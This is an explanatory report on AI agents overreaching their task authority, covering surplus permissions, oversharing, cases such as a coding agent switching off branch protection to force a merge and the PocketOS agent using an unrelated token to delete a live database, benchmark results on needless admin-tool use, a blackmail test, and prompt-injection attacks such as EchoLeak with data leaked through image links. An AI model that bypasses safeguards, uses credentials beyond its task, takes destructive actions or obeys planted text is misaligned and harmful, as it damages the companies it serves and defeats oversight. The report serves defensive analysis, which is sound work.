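| Investigating a fault in a live system | 13 | At least 3 | At most 10 |
| Typical request in the checked sample | About 11.5 | 2 to 4 | About 7.5 to 9.5 |

For a typical request, roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the agent's permissions are surplus. This count treats all permissions as equal, although sending email to outsiders is much riskier than reading a wiki. It also understates the excess within each permission. For example, the Confluence permission opens every page the agent can reach, but the task needs only one. The company is fictional and a single reviewer checked the labels, so the dataset illustrates well how the surplus arises but can't show how large it is in real companies.

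### Oversharing

Oversharing means giving more people access to a file than need it. For example, an HR manager might share a spreadsheet of salaries with "Everyone" because a colleague can't open the link. The file sits in a folder that nobody else visits. Five years later, an employee asks an agent what a fair salary for her job is. The agent searches everything she is allowed to open, finds the spreadsheet and quotes her colleagues' pay. She has done nothing wrong, and the access controls have worked as the company set them.

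Files like this are common in Microsoft 365, the office software that many companies use, according to a study by Syskit, which sells tools for managing it. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Syskit surveyed 327 people responsible for Microsoft 365 at American and British organisations with at least 500 employees. Of those surveyed, 41% said their organisation had SharePoint sites (shared document libraries) open to all staff without restriction, and 33% said it had files shared with "Everyone". Syskit's *State of M365 governance report 2026* (2026) adds that 58% admitted departments could open confidential content they shouldn't see.

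Only 43% of organisations had completed a thorough review of permissions and oversharing before they deployed AI tools or agents; the rest had done a partial review or none. It isn't entirely clear which organisations this percentage covers. Poireault reports that 76% had deployed or piloted an AI tool on their Microsoft 365 data, but Syskit's webinar announcement, *Oversharing, agents, and the tools most teams aren't running often enough*, says that 99% had deployed agents.

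ShareGate, which also sells Microsoft 365 management tools, ran its own survey. It found that 51% of organisations had completed an organisation-wide review since turning on AI tools, according to Manchester Times' *Nearly 1 in 3 Organizations Report AI-Driven Data Exposure Incidents*. Syskit's 43% refers to reviews before deployment, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Even the 43% may be too high, because some of the reviews reported as thorough were probably less thorough than respondents believed. Only 4% of Syskit's respondents said they could produce a complete report of who has access to what within an hour, and 55% would need a day or longer. Just 9% let an agent inherit all the permissions of whoever deployed it, but an agent with much narrower rights can still open a file that the company has shared with everyone.

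### Why companies don't simply grant less

Access that is too narrow stops agents from doing useful work. Noyan first compared the 600 requests with the departments' roles and found 46 cases where a plausible work request needed a permission its department didn't have. For example, the company's engineers routinely received email from outside, but their role didn't let them read it. Noyan reduced these cases to three by widening the roles and clarifying the policy. But a permission added to a role is available for every task in that department, so each addition also gave unneeded access to other requests.

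The access a task needs can also change as the agent works. An agent investigating a fault may start by reading the ticket, then need to inspect the code, and then need to run it to reproduce the bug. Nobody could have predicted those needs from the original request. Parkinson and colleagues warn that if the agent has to ask each time, users are likely to approve broad increases in access just to get on with the work.

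People aren't especially good at predicting these needs either. In Noyan's check, the reviewer and the model disagreed about 20 of the 60 requests. On a second look, the reviewer decided that the model had been right about 10 of them and that their own first answer had been right about 8, with 2 unclear. The reviewer could read each finished request, while an administrator setting up a new agent has to guess what people will ask.

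If a company issued credentials separately for each task, it wouldn't have to fix the agent's access in advance, but something would still have to work out what each task needs. Noyan suggests starting in an observation mode, in which the agent keeps its full role while the system records every action that a narrower policy would have blocked. The company carries the full risk during that period, but it learns which permissions the agent uses. A few weeks of records would still miss a permission the agent needs only once a year.

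## Why agents go beyond their task when nobody is attacking

Even at a company that has removed every surplus permission, an agent can overreach, meaning act beyond its task authority, without breaking any access rule. Permissions determine which systems an agent can reach and what kinds of action it can take there, but they don't record what anyone asked the agent to do. That request is usually a sentence an employee typed, and the payment system or database that handles the agent's calls never receives it.

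Security teams may not be looking for agents that go beyond their task when nobody is attacking. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* argues that the standard lists of threats to AI agents are built around an attacker. Microsoft's 2026 update to its own list added seven kinds of failure, and Cyera reads all seven as assuming an attack. OWASP, a non-profit group whose security rankings many companies use, does list "Rogue Agents" that cause harm without one, but Cyera thinks the list treats them as edge cases. OpenAI, however, tells companies to test for approved actions that combine into an unintended business effect, and for agents that repeat an action until it disrupts a service.

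### A payment that passes every check

The invoice agent in OpenAI's guide, which tries to renew a lapsing subscription, is the simplest case of overreach. The payment system checks only that the credential is valid, the supplier is approved and the amount is under the limit, so the payment goes through. The company is then committed to another year of a service that someone may have been planning to drop.

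None of the agent's settings is wrong. Lowering the limit or removing the supplier from the list would block ordinary invoices. OpenAI writes that "a runtime credential is not task authority", and here the company has no check on whether the payment belongs to the task.

OpenAI's remedy is to let the agent pay routine invoices but send any new commitment to a person, and to enforce that limit outside the agent. For example, the payment system could require every payment to match a purchase order that an employee has approved. A subscription renewal wouldn't normally have one, so the system would block it. But the check depends on accurate purchase records. If last year's order for the subscription is still open, the renewal may match it.

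The guide also suggests judging a deployment by its "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome an agent can cause before somebody else has to decide. For the invoice agent, that includes committing the company to a year's contract. With the purchase-order check in place, an attempted renewal only adds a request to somebody's queue.

### Violations that no single step contains

The renewal was a single wrong payment, but other violations arise from a combination of actions that are each allowed and may even be part of the task. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an agent that reads a database and later sends an email outside the company. Each action is harmless alone, but the email may contain data from the database.

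They call the agent's series of steps its path, and define a company's rule as a function of four inputs:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent's identity, including its owner and purpose. P is the path so far, in which each step has a type, an input and an output. The agent's proposed next action is s*, and Σ is a shared record of what all the company's agents have done. The result is the probability that taking s* would break the rule. A company can compute this probability before the agent acts, while it can still stop the action.

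Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only A and the type of s*. It gives 0 if the agent is allowed to take this type of action and 1 if it isn't, regardless of what happened earlier.

One of the proposed rules scores any proposed action that would send something outside the company. It takes the highest sensitivity level of any data the agent has read and divides it by the top level of the scale. On a scale that runs to 5, if an agent has read only the public price list, at level 1, and proposes to email a customer, the email scores 1/5, or 0.2. If the agent had also opened the salary file, at level 4, the same email would score 0.8, whereas access control gives 0 in both cases.

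These numbers are scores, not measured probabilities, since nobody has counted how often such an email leaks a salary. To combine rules, Kaptein and colleagues multiply the chances of each rule holding and subtract the result from 1, so an email that scores 0.8 on one rule and 0.5 on another gets 1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9. That equals the chance of breaking at least one rule only if the violations are independent, which they rarely are when both rules apply to the same email.

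Some violations involve two agents. A bank keeps its advisers, who know about pending deals, apart from its traders, who could profit from knowing. Suppose an adviser's agent reads a deal file and then hands a job to the traders' agent. Both agents stay within their own permissions, yet information may have crossed the barrier. The definition includes the shared record because only a check that covers both agents' paths can catch this kind of violation.

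*Most risky AI agent behavior needs no attacker* (Zorz, 2026) describes a real case from Pluto Security, a company that monitors how other organisations use AI. A developer asked a coding agent to merge a change into a project, but the project's branch protection, a set of rules that a change must satisfy first, blocked the merge. The agent switched the protection off, merged the change and switched the protection back on. It evidently had permission to change the setting, but using that permission to get round the block was a violation. Afterwards the setting looked as it had before, and Pluto found the episode only in the agent's conversation log.

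Kaptein and colleagues propose a framework but report no experiments, and two of the three are affiliated with a company, Kyvvu. Their approach also depends on someone thinking of a dangerous combination of tools before an agent stumbles on it. An agent with a few dozen tools can combine them in many ways, and the researchers concede that blocking one route can push an agent onto another that nobody anticipated.

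### When the first attempt fails

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested how readily agents choose a more powerful tool than they need. They built 544 scenarios in areas such as databases, healthcare and cloud infrastructure. Each gives the agent a task and six tools, any of which can do the whole job. Three are narrow, and the other three have more power than the job requires, such as administrator rights or the ability to skip a safety check. Two AI models judged whether every tool was sufficient, and two human reviewers then checked each scenario.

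Each narrow tool returns a temporary error on the first call, such as a message that the service is briefly unavailable, and works on the second. The powerful tools work immediately. An agent that tries the narrow tool again will succeed, and it has five turns to do so. The researchers counted every scenario in which the agent used a powerful tool while a narrow one was still available.

In one scenario, a user asks an agent to enrol a student in a biology course and mentions that she has met the requirements. The agent, which runs on a small model, Qwen3-4B, calls the normal enrolment tool and gets an error with an instruction to retry. Instead of retrying, it calls an administrator tool that enrols the student without the usual checks. The student ends up in the right course, so the user would have no reason to complain.

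The overall rates in this table are averages of the researchers' results for each kind of risk, weighted by the number of scenarios for each. The other two columns cover two of the five kinds of excess in the test. Using administrator-level rights needlessly was the most or second most common kind for every model. Affecting more users or systems than necessary was the least common kind for all six models with overall rates above 30%.

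| Model | All scenarios | Needlessly used administrator-level rights | Needlessly affected more users or systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 83% | 37% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 56% | 73% | 28% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43% | 52% | 24% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37% | 50% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33% | 42% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 32% | 37% | 22% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 22% | 27% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 27% | 6% |
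| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 14% | 2% |
| GLM-5 | 9% | 13% | 1% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 3% | 4% | 1% |

Parkinson and colleagues cited this test and reported that six of the eleven models were above 30%. But their summary leaves out how much the results depended on the errors. GPT-5.2 used an unnecessarily powerful tool in 53 scenarios. It chose that tool first in only 5 of them. In 13 it switched after one narrow tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed.

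So these rates describe jobs in which the cautious route always fails at first and the powerful one never does. They would presumably be lower in everyday work. Still, expired passwords and busy servers are common, and the test suggests that surplus permissions matter most when such problems occur. Several models did worse on infrastructure tasks than on most others, including DeepSeek-v3.2 at 46% and Grok 4.1 Fast at 43%. Yang and colleagues suspect that models treat powerful actions as a normal part of troubleshooting. If so, agents are least restrained in the systems where overstepping would do a company the most damage.

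### What instructions and training change

Telling agents to be careful only partly solves the problem. Yang and colleagues added a security principle to some models' standing instructions, telling the agent to prefer the least powerful tool, avoid elevated permissions unless necessary, and retry at the same level before moving up. The models overreached less often, but the effect weakened once narrow tools had failed, which is when the instruction is most needed.

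Zorz cites a different, deliberately artificial test by Anthropic, in which its model Claude Opus 4 had a goal of its own and blackmailed a fictional executive in 96% of runs. Adding three rules cut that to 37%. Anthropic says it hasn't seen such behaviour in real use. The test is very different from handling invoices and enrolments, but there too, written rules greatly reduced the behaviour without eliminating it.

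Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues applied an existing method for this to two small models, and both became far more likely to refuse. But one still chose overpowered tools in 63% of scenarios, down from 69%, and the other's rate rose from 50% to 61%. This makes sense because a request to enroll a student, for example, isn't harmful. The model has no reason to refuse it and only has to choose between a modest way of doing it and an excessive one.

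Training aimed at that choice worked much better. The researchers showed three small models worked examples of careful tool choice, then had them practise, rewarding them for finishing with narrow tools and penalising them for using powerful ones too early. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 65% to 27%, and the best of the three reached 19%. The models lost at most about three points on any test of general ability.

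The method probably works less well than that result suggests. The practice sessions used the same pattern as the test, with narrow tools that failed once and then worked, so the models may partly have learned that a second try always succeeds. Yang and colleagues also ran everything in simulation. Even in these tests, the trained Qwen3-8B overreached in more than a quarter of scenarios, so a company couldn't rely on this training to protect a payment system.

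### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. The agent ran in Cursor, a programming tool, on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The hosting company Railway stored the data. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) dates the post to 25 April.

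By Crane's account, the agent was doing routine work in staging, a separate environment for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway storage volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed a token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.

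The agent then sent Railway a single request to delete the volume that held the live database, and Railway's system did so without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups. PocketOS's newest usable copy was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers arriving at their counters. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

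Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes a 27 April message from Crane saying so. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer is running again with all its data.

Some summaries of the case get the outcome wrong. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study for Cyera, say that some recent data was permanently lost, but the missing months were later restored. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives a 30-hour outage. That figure probably comes from Crane's post, which said more than 30 hours had passed with no answer on recovery, but by then customers were working again from the old copy.

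### Which parts of the account are reliable

Abdelwahab confirms the request, the token stored on the user's machine and the immediate deletion. The earlier steps, including the staging task, the mismatch and the search for a token, rest mainly on Crane's account. Crane was in the middle of a crisis, blamed both suppliers and had already contacted lawyers. The account could still be accurate, and Railway also says that nobody told the agent to delete a database.

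The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence. Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, then published its reply. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, that it hadn't read Railway's documentation, and that it had violated every principle it was given. A user in a forum thread that reposted Crane's account objected that the agent hadn't confessed to anything, because it is "a token-predicting chat model".

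The objection is right about motive. When someone asks a model for its reasons, it produces text that fits the conversation, and an apology fits a conversation about a destroyed database. The session log could confirm some of the reply, such as whether the agent had opened the documentation, but not the claim that it "guessed".

The reply also overstates how clear the rules were. The rule it quotes forbids destructive "git commands", which alter a project's code and its history, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. The agent plainly violated the spirit of the rule, but anyone writing such rules has to foresee the destructive action, as with rules about paths.

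### The agent, the token and the backups

The agent at PocketOS failed in three ways. It didn't stop to ask when it encountered a mismatch, it took a destructive step that nobody had requested, and it used a credential from outside its task to do so.

The token could do far more than manage domains. Crane says that Railway's tokens can't be limited and that every one is "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers narrower tokens and that this one had the widest scope, though he admits that the process for creating it didn't make the choice obvious. Both may have a point, because the narrower types he describes, apart from OAuth, restrict a token to certain workspaces, projects or environments, not to certain actions. A token for managing the live site's domains would probably have needed access to the live environment, so it might still have been able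 to delete the volume.

The backups failed because a single request could remove them along with the original data. According to Railway's documentation, which Crane cites, wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters. Those copies presumably saved the data in the end, but they were little use on Saturday morning, when the customer couldn't see them. Railway's web dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the route the agent used did not. Railway has since added the same delay to that route and to the deletion of backups.

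A better-behaved agent would have prevented the episode. A token that covered only domains would have made the request fail, although the agent might have kept looking for another token. The 48-hour delay would have reduced a lost weekend to a short interruption, no matter who sent the request.

A fixed set of tools limits what an agent can reach, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within its task. OpenAI's invoice agent, for example, uses only tools its company approved. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own connector for agents because its tools are fixed, but goes too far in concluding "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue".

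### How often it happens

Zorz reports the largest count of cases besides PocketOS. Pluto's software, which rates conversations between people and AI tools for risk, produced 74,037 findings of medium risk or higher in September and October. About 40,700 of them (55%) were tool misuse, in which an agent used tools it legitimately had in a way that endangered data or systems. Less than 1% were prompt injections that hijacked an agent's goal.

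Pluto's findings are warnings from its software, not confirmed incidents, and the 55% is a share of those warnings, so it doesn't measure how often agents overreach. Pluto's per-session figures are more useful for that, though they cover every kind of risk, not only misuse of tools. In September, its software rated about 10% of sessions that produced code or automations at medium risk or higher, compared with 3% of sessions that produced other things, such as documents.

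The low figure for prompt injection may be an undercount. A hijacked agent also misuses its legitimate tools, so if the software doesn't detect the planted text, it may classify the case as tool misuse. This is unlikely to reverse the order, because the gap between 55% and 1% is so wide. The low figure also doesn't make hijacking less dangerous, since an attacker picks the most damaging action available and an agent that strays from its task without being attacked usually doesn't.

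Halamish and Tokarev counted published incidents instead. They gathered 7,246 records from incident databases, the security press and developers' forums, dating from September 2023 to May 2026. An AI model sorted the records, and the research team reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system directly harmed an organisation with no outside attacker.

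The total of 188 is hard to reconstruct. The study's three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, so some cases may belong to two categories or the totals may cover different sets. The examples also go beyond overreach in companies. They include robotaxis that stranded passengers, a private user whose agent moved about 1,446 units of a digital currency between accounts, and agents stuck in loops that ran up bills of 47,000 dollars. An agent stuck in a loop doesn't finish its task, but it may never go beyond it.

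Deletion of data or code was the largest specific group, with 65 incidents. In one case the study takes from press reports, an Amazon troubleshooting agent chose to "delete and recreate" part of a live environment, and a cost-analysis service was down for about 13 hours. Halamish and Tokarev report a sharp rise in incidents from December 2025, after only 27 between January and November. They link the rise to the spread of coding agents, which is plausible, but more people were also looking for such stories by then. Many companies don't disclose their incidents, so the true number is surely higher, though nobody knows by how much.

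Sixty-five percent of enterprises have seen an agent act out of scope, according to a survey by Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, for Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents. This is the figure CISOs are most likely to see. Cequence's *New Cequence & EMA Research* describes the sample as 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. According to TechInformed, 29% reported a measurable impact and 36% a near miss that somebody caught. Just over a third knew of no such action, and 1% were unsure.

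More than half of the 65% therefore consists of near misses. These still matter because an agent tried something it shouldn't have. But the question covered actions outside an agent's "intended scope or authorized access", so the answers mix overreach with plain breaches of permission. The report also doesn't break down the 29% by type or severity, so a small unexpected bill and a leaked customer file could both count. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* wrongly gives the 29% as a share of the 65%, which would reduce it to 19% of all respondents.

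In its report, quoted by IT Brew, EMA blames excess permissions, calling the widening gap between standing permissions and task needs "the direct mechanism" behind the 65%. EMA may well be right. In the same sample, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than needed, but *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that only 32.7% provisioned agents with least privilege. However, to support EMA's claim, the survey would have to show that companies with looser permissions had more incidents, and these percentages can't show that because they describe the whole sample.

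Business Wire reports that only 8% of respondents to a Cloud Security Alliance survey, paid for by the vendor Zenity, said that agents never exceed their intended permissions. The other 92% presumably include people who answered "rarely" or didn't know.

Research on desktop agents, which operate a computer much as a person would, gives some support from outside the security industry. The OECD's *AI Agents Cause Digital Harm Through Blind Goal Pursuit* (2026) summarises work by researchers at UC Riverside, Microsoft, Nvidia and elsewhere. The agents studied often pursued a task regardless of context. Some deleted databases, disabled firewalls or falsified tax forms.

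### Agents that reached another company's systems

An agent's overreach can also harm an outside organisation. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, with no human attacker involved, according to *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Apps Flags Five Attack Classes* (Cross, 2026).

Developers test models in ways that most companies never would, so this case is a poor guide to how often a refund agent will misbehave. But it does matter for estimating blast radius, because a CISO who counts only the company's own systems may be leaving out everything an agent can reach over the internet.

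### Would a careless employee have done the same?

Some security specialists would call all this an ordinary failure of access control. An employee in a hurry could have found the same token and used it to delete the same database. Engineers were deleting live databases by mistake long before anyone connected an agent to one. On this view, the faults worth fixing at PocketOS are that the token had too many permissions and that nobody could undo the deletion.

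This is mostly right about how the damage became so large. Railway's 48-hour delay protects its customers from mistakes by tired engineers as much as from mistakes by agents. Even violations spread over several steps existed before agents, as did safeguards against them. For example, many companies don't let the employee who adds a new supplier also approve payments to it, because either power is harmless without the other.

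It explains less well how the trouble starts. Most employees who met a mismatched credential in a test system would ask a colleague before searching unrelated files for another one. Abdelwahab similarly says that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. But this is a hosting company's impression, and neither the surveys nor the experiments compare agents with people. In the situation Yang and colleagues tested, plenty of employees would also use the administrator tool after two error messages. It is therefore unclear whether agents overreach more often than staff doing the same work.

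After an incident, a company can retrain or dismiss a careless employee, and the employee's colleagues will probably be more careful for a while. But an agent that has apologised in writing may do the same thing in its next session unless somebody changes its instructions, tools or permissions. Thousands of companies also use the same few models, so a bad habit in one model turns up at every company that uses it, whereas careless employees tend to be careless in different ways.

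The usual explanation, an access failure, fits the invoice agent worst. Its credential, supplier list and payment limit were all reasonable, so there was no such failure to fix.

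## How outside text can turn an agent's access against its owner

An outsider can also push an agent beyond its task without a password, by getting text in front of it in an email, a web page or a form on the company's own site. In a prompt injection, the agent mistakes this text for an instruction and acts on it with its owner's access. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), a blog post by Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", traces the name to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and a badly built site runs it.

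Suppose the customer's message about the broken kettle ends with a paragraph telling any AI that reads it to look up other customers' details and put them in the reply. When the support employee asks the agent to prepare the refund, the harness fetches the message and adds it to the same text as the employee's request. The model chooses its next action from all of that text. Willison explains that models can't reliably weigh an instruction by its source because everything reaches them as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words). The model may ignore the extra paragraph. If it doesn't, it requests a search of the customer database, and the harness runs the search with the service account's key. The database returns the details because the request looks ordinary and the credential is valid. If the company lets the agent send its own replies, the agent then sends the details to the attacker.

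Making models ignore any instruction they find in a document would guard against these attacks, but it would also remove much of what makes agents useful. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that is summarising a GitLab issue, finds that it depends on another issue, and summarises both. The user didn't ask for the second summary but would probably be glad of it. This case differs from an attack in where the text came from and how far it changed the job, and an agent often cannot reliably tell where text came from.

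### The confused deputy

The underlying problem has an older name in computer security, the "confused deputy" problem. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. In the standard example, a compiler (a program that translates code) has permission to write to the billing file so that it can record usage. A user with no right to touch that file asks the compiler to save its output there, and the compiler overwrites the bills without the user having to break into anything.

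Surapani and colleagues argue that prompt injection is as much a failure of authorisation as a weakness of language models. A stranger who emails an employee has no authority in the company, but if the employee's agent follows instructions in the email, the stranger gets to use the employee's authority. An inbox is particularly awkward because it holds private data that the agent is allowed to read and also lets anyone write to the agent. On this view, a system should check both the agent's credential and whether the text behind the request was allowed to prompt it.

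The agent that deleted firewall logs for a malicious insider was also a confused deputy, but the insider needed to be able to give the agent instructions. Prompt injection extends that ability to anyone who can send the company an email.

### Three conditions for theft

Willison argued in June 2025 that data theft becomes easy when an agent has access to private data, reads text an attacker could have written, and can send information out. He called this combination the "lethal trifecta". An agent that reads hostile text but lacks the other two abilities isn't necessarily dangerous.

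An agent can send information out in many ways besides email. If it can load an image from a web address, an attacker can have the agent include stolen data in the address, and the attacker's server records the request. A link can leak data the same way when a user clicks it. A single connector can also meet all three conditions. A GitHub connector could let an agent read public issues written by strangers, open private repositories, and publish proposed changes containing what it found in those repositories.

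Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state (alter something in a system) or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three shouldn't run autonomously, and at a minimum needs supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. The rule lets what an agent can do change partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web with no access to internal systems, then permanently lose outside communication before gaining that access. The loss has to be permanent because the hostile text may still be in the session.

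Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it covers payments and deletions as well as leaks. An attacker who gets the refund agent to refund an order that never existed has stolen money without any data leaving the company. Meta's version therefore suits a CISO whose agents can move money or change production systems better. The refund agent has all three of Meta's properties, so it complies with Meta's rule if an employee approves each refund, but not if it issues refunds by itself overnight.

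### An assistant that reads mail and searches files

A company might have an AI assistant that reads its sales team's incoming mail, searches shared files for answers, and sends replies. A stranger could email it an instruction to find what other customers pay and include that in the reply. Meta describes three ways to stop such an attack on a similar email assistant, and this company could use the same three.

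A company could keep untrusted text away from the model by letting the assistant process mail only from approved senders. But then the sales team can't use the assistant for mail from new customers, which may be the reason for having it. Untrusted text can also still get through, since an approved supplier may forward a stranger's message, or an attacker may have taken over the supplier's mailbox. Shared files may contain outside text too, such as a downloaded brochure.

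To take away the private data, the company would have to switch off the file search. It would also have to limit the assistant to the current message and public information, because the rest of the mailbox is full of private data, such as old contracts and password resets. An attacker might still get the assistant to send a foolish reply in the company's name, but there would be little to steal. The assistant would also answer far fewer questions.

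The remaining choice is to let the assistant only write drafts, which an employee then sends. The model may still put the secret prices in a draft, so the defence depends on the employee reading it properly. The company must also block images and links, or the data could leave without anyone pressing "send".

In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison considers this last element the easiest to restrict without making the system much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT restricts it by limiting outgoing network requests, but injected text can still affect the answer. An assistant that can't send data out could still give the sales team false bank details for a supplier, and an employee could then pay the attacker. Meta's rule has the same limit, and Meta adds that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excess privileges.

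### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw they called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's email and documents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an attacker could use a simple email to extract any data in Copilot's context, meaning the material it was processing, without needing the user to do anything in particular. Microsoft finished the fix in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June.

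*EchoLeak*, a case study of the flaw by Reddy and Gujral, adds that the attacker needed no login and that the email got past the classifier Microsoft had built to catch such attacks. All three of Willison's conditions were present in a standard Microsoft product. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and customers didn't have to do anything to receive the fix, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*.

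The same article reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw maliciously. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* cites Microsoft's statement that attackers did not reach sensitive user data. This is fairly reassuring, because Microsoft runs the service and was presumably well placed to look for traces of an attack. Its customers would have found it hard to check the claim.

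Researchers have since found related flaws in other office products. In 2025, Noma Security showed that an outsider could plant instructions in a sales enquiry form and have Salesforce's agent leak customer contacts when an employee later asked about the enquiry. Salesforce restricted which sites the page could load images from, but its list included an expired domain, which the researchers registered. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. The agent could email its own user without approval, and images in those emails could send data out when the user opened them. Suppliers usually fix such flaws quickly by blocking the route by which data leaves, but they can't do that when a customer has assembled the dangerous combination from several suppliers' tools.

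### How often attacks succeed

Developers publish the results of prompt injection tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Attack success rates vary widely with the setting, so a coding score is of little use to a security chief buying a browser agent. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model controlled a computer screen. For Opus 4.8 in May, VentureBeat gives a success rate of 7.03% per attempt for coding, and about 31% for browsing before safeguards.

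Newer models resist these attacks much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5's browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. Its successor, Opus 5.5, matched or beat it on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a score for OpenAI's model that means 2.87% of attacks through outside content succeeded. The largest independent test is a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran with participation from the American and British governments' AI institutes. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models.

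| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Controlling a screen | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Controlling a screen | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 1 | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | General test by Gray Swan, a security firm | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
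| GPT-6 Sol | Outside content | Not stated | 2.87% | Cross |
| 13 models | Public competition | 1 | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model | Dziemian and colleagues |

If an attack fails in all n independent trials, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. For 129 scenarios, that limit is 2.3%. Anthropic also commissioned a test of Claude Code, its coding agent, in a mode that checks actions automatically instead of asking the user. None of the 720 attempts succeeded, which would put the limit at 0.4% if the attempts were independent. They weren't, because the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Counting each scenario as one trial gives a limit of about 4%.

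Even that limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack on the same product and succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor benefits from that finding, but Rehberger's result makes it easy to believe. Models have become much harder to hijack, but a test in which no attack succeeded doesn't show that a determined attacker will fail.

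### Why a low rate can still be too high

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Here (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n attempts fail. At the competition's lowest success rate, 0.5%, the chance that at least one of a hundred emails succeeds is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%.

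| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula tends to overstate the danger. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single attempt against a model from November 2025 succeeded 4.7% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. For Opus 4.6 controlling a screen, the formula predicts practically 100% after 200 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6%. The likely reason is that attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others, so further attempts in the harder ones achieve little.

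Anyone can buy access to the model behind a company's agent and test emails on it until one works. The attacker then sends the company only that email, so the company never sees the hundred failed attempts that might have led it to block the sender. The same text may also work on other companies that use that model.

This is why security specialists are unimpressed by rates that would be excellent in most other fields, where failures usually happen by chance. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a check correctly refuses access 99% of the time, attackers can search systematically for inputs that fall into the other 1% and exploit them. Still, whether 0.5% is acceptable depends on what a successful attack can reach. It might be fine for an agent that reads public web pages and drafts summaries, but not for one that can open the payroll file and send email.

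### Connectors and add-on skills

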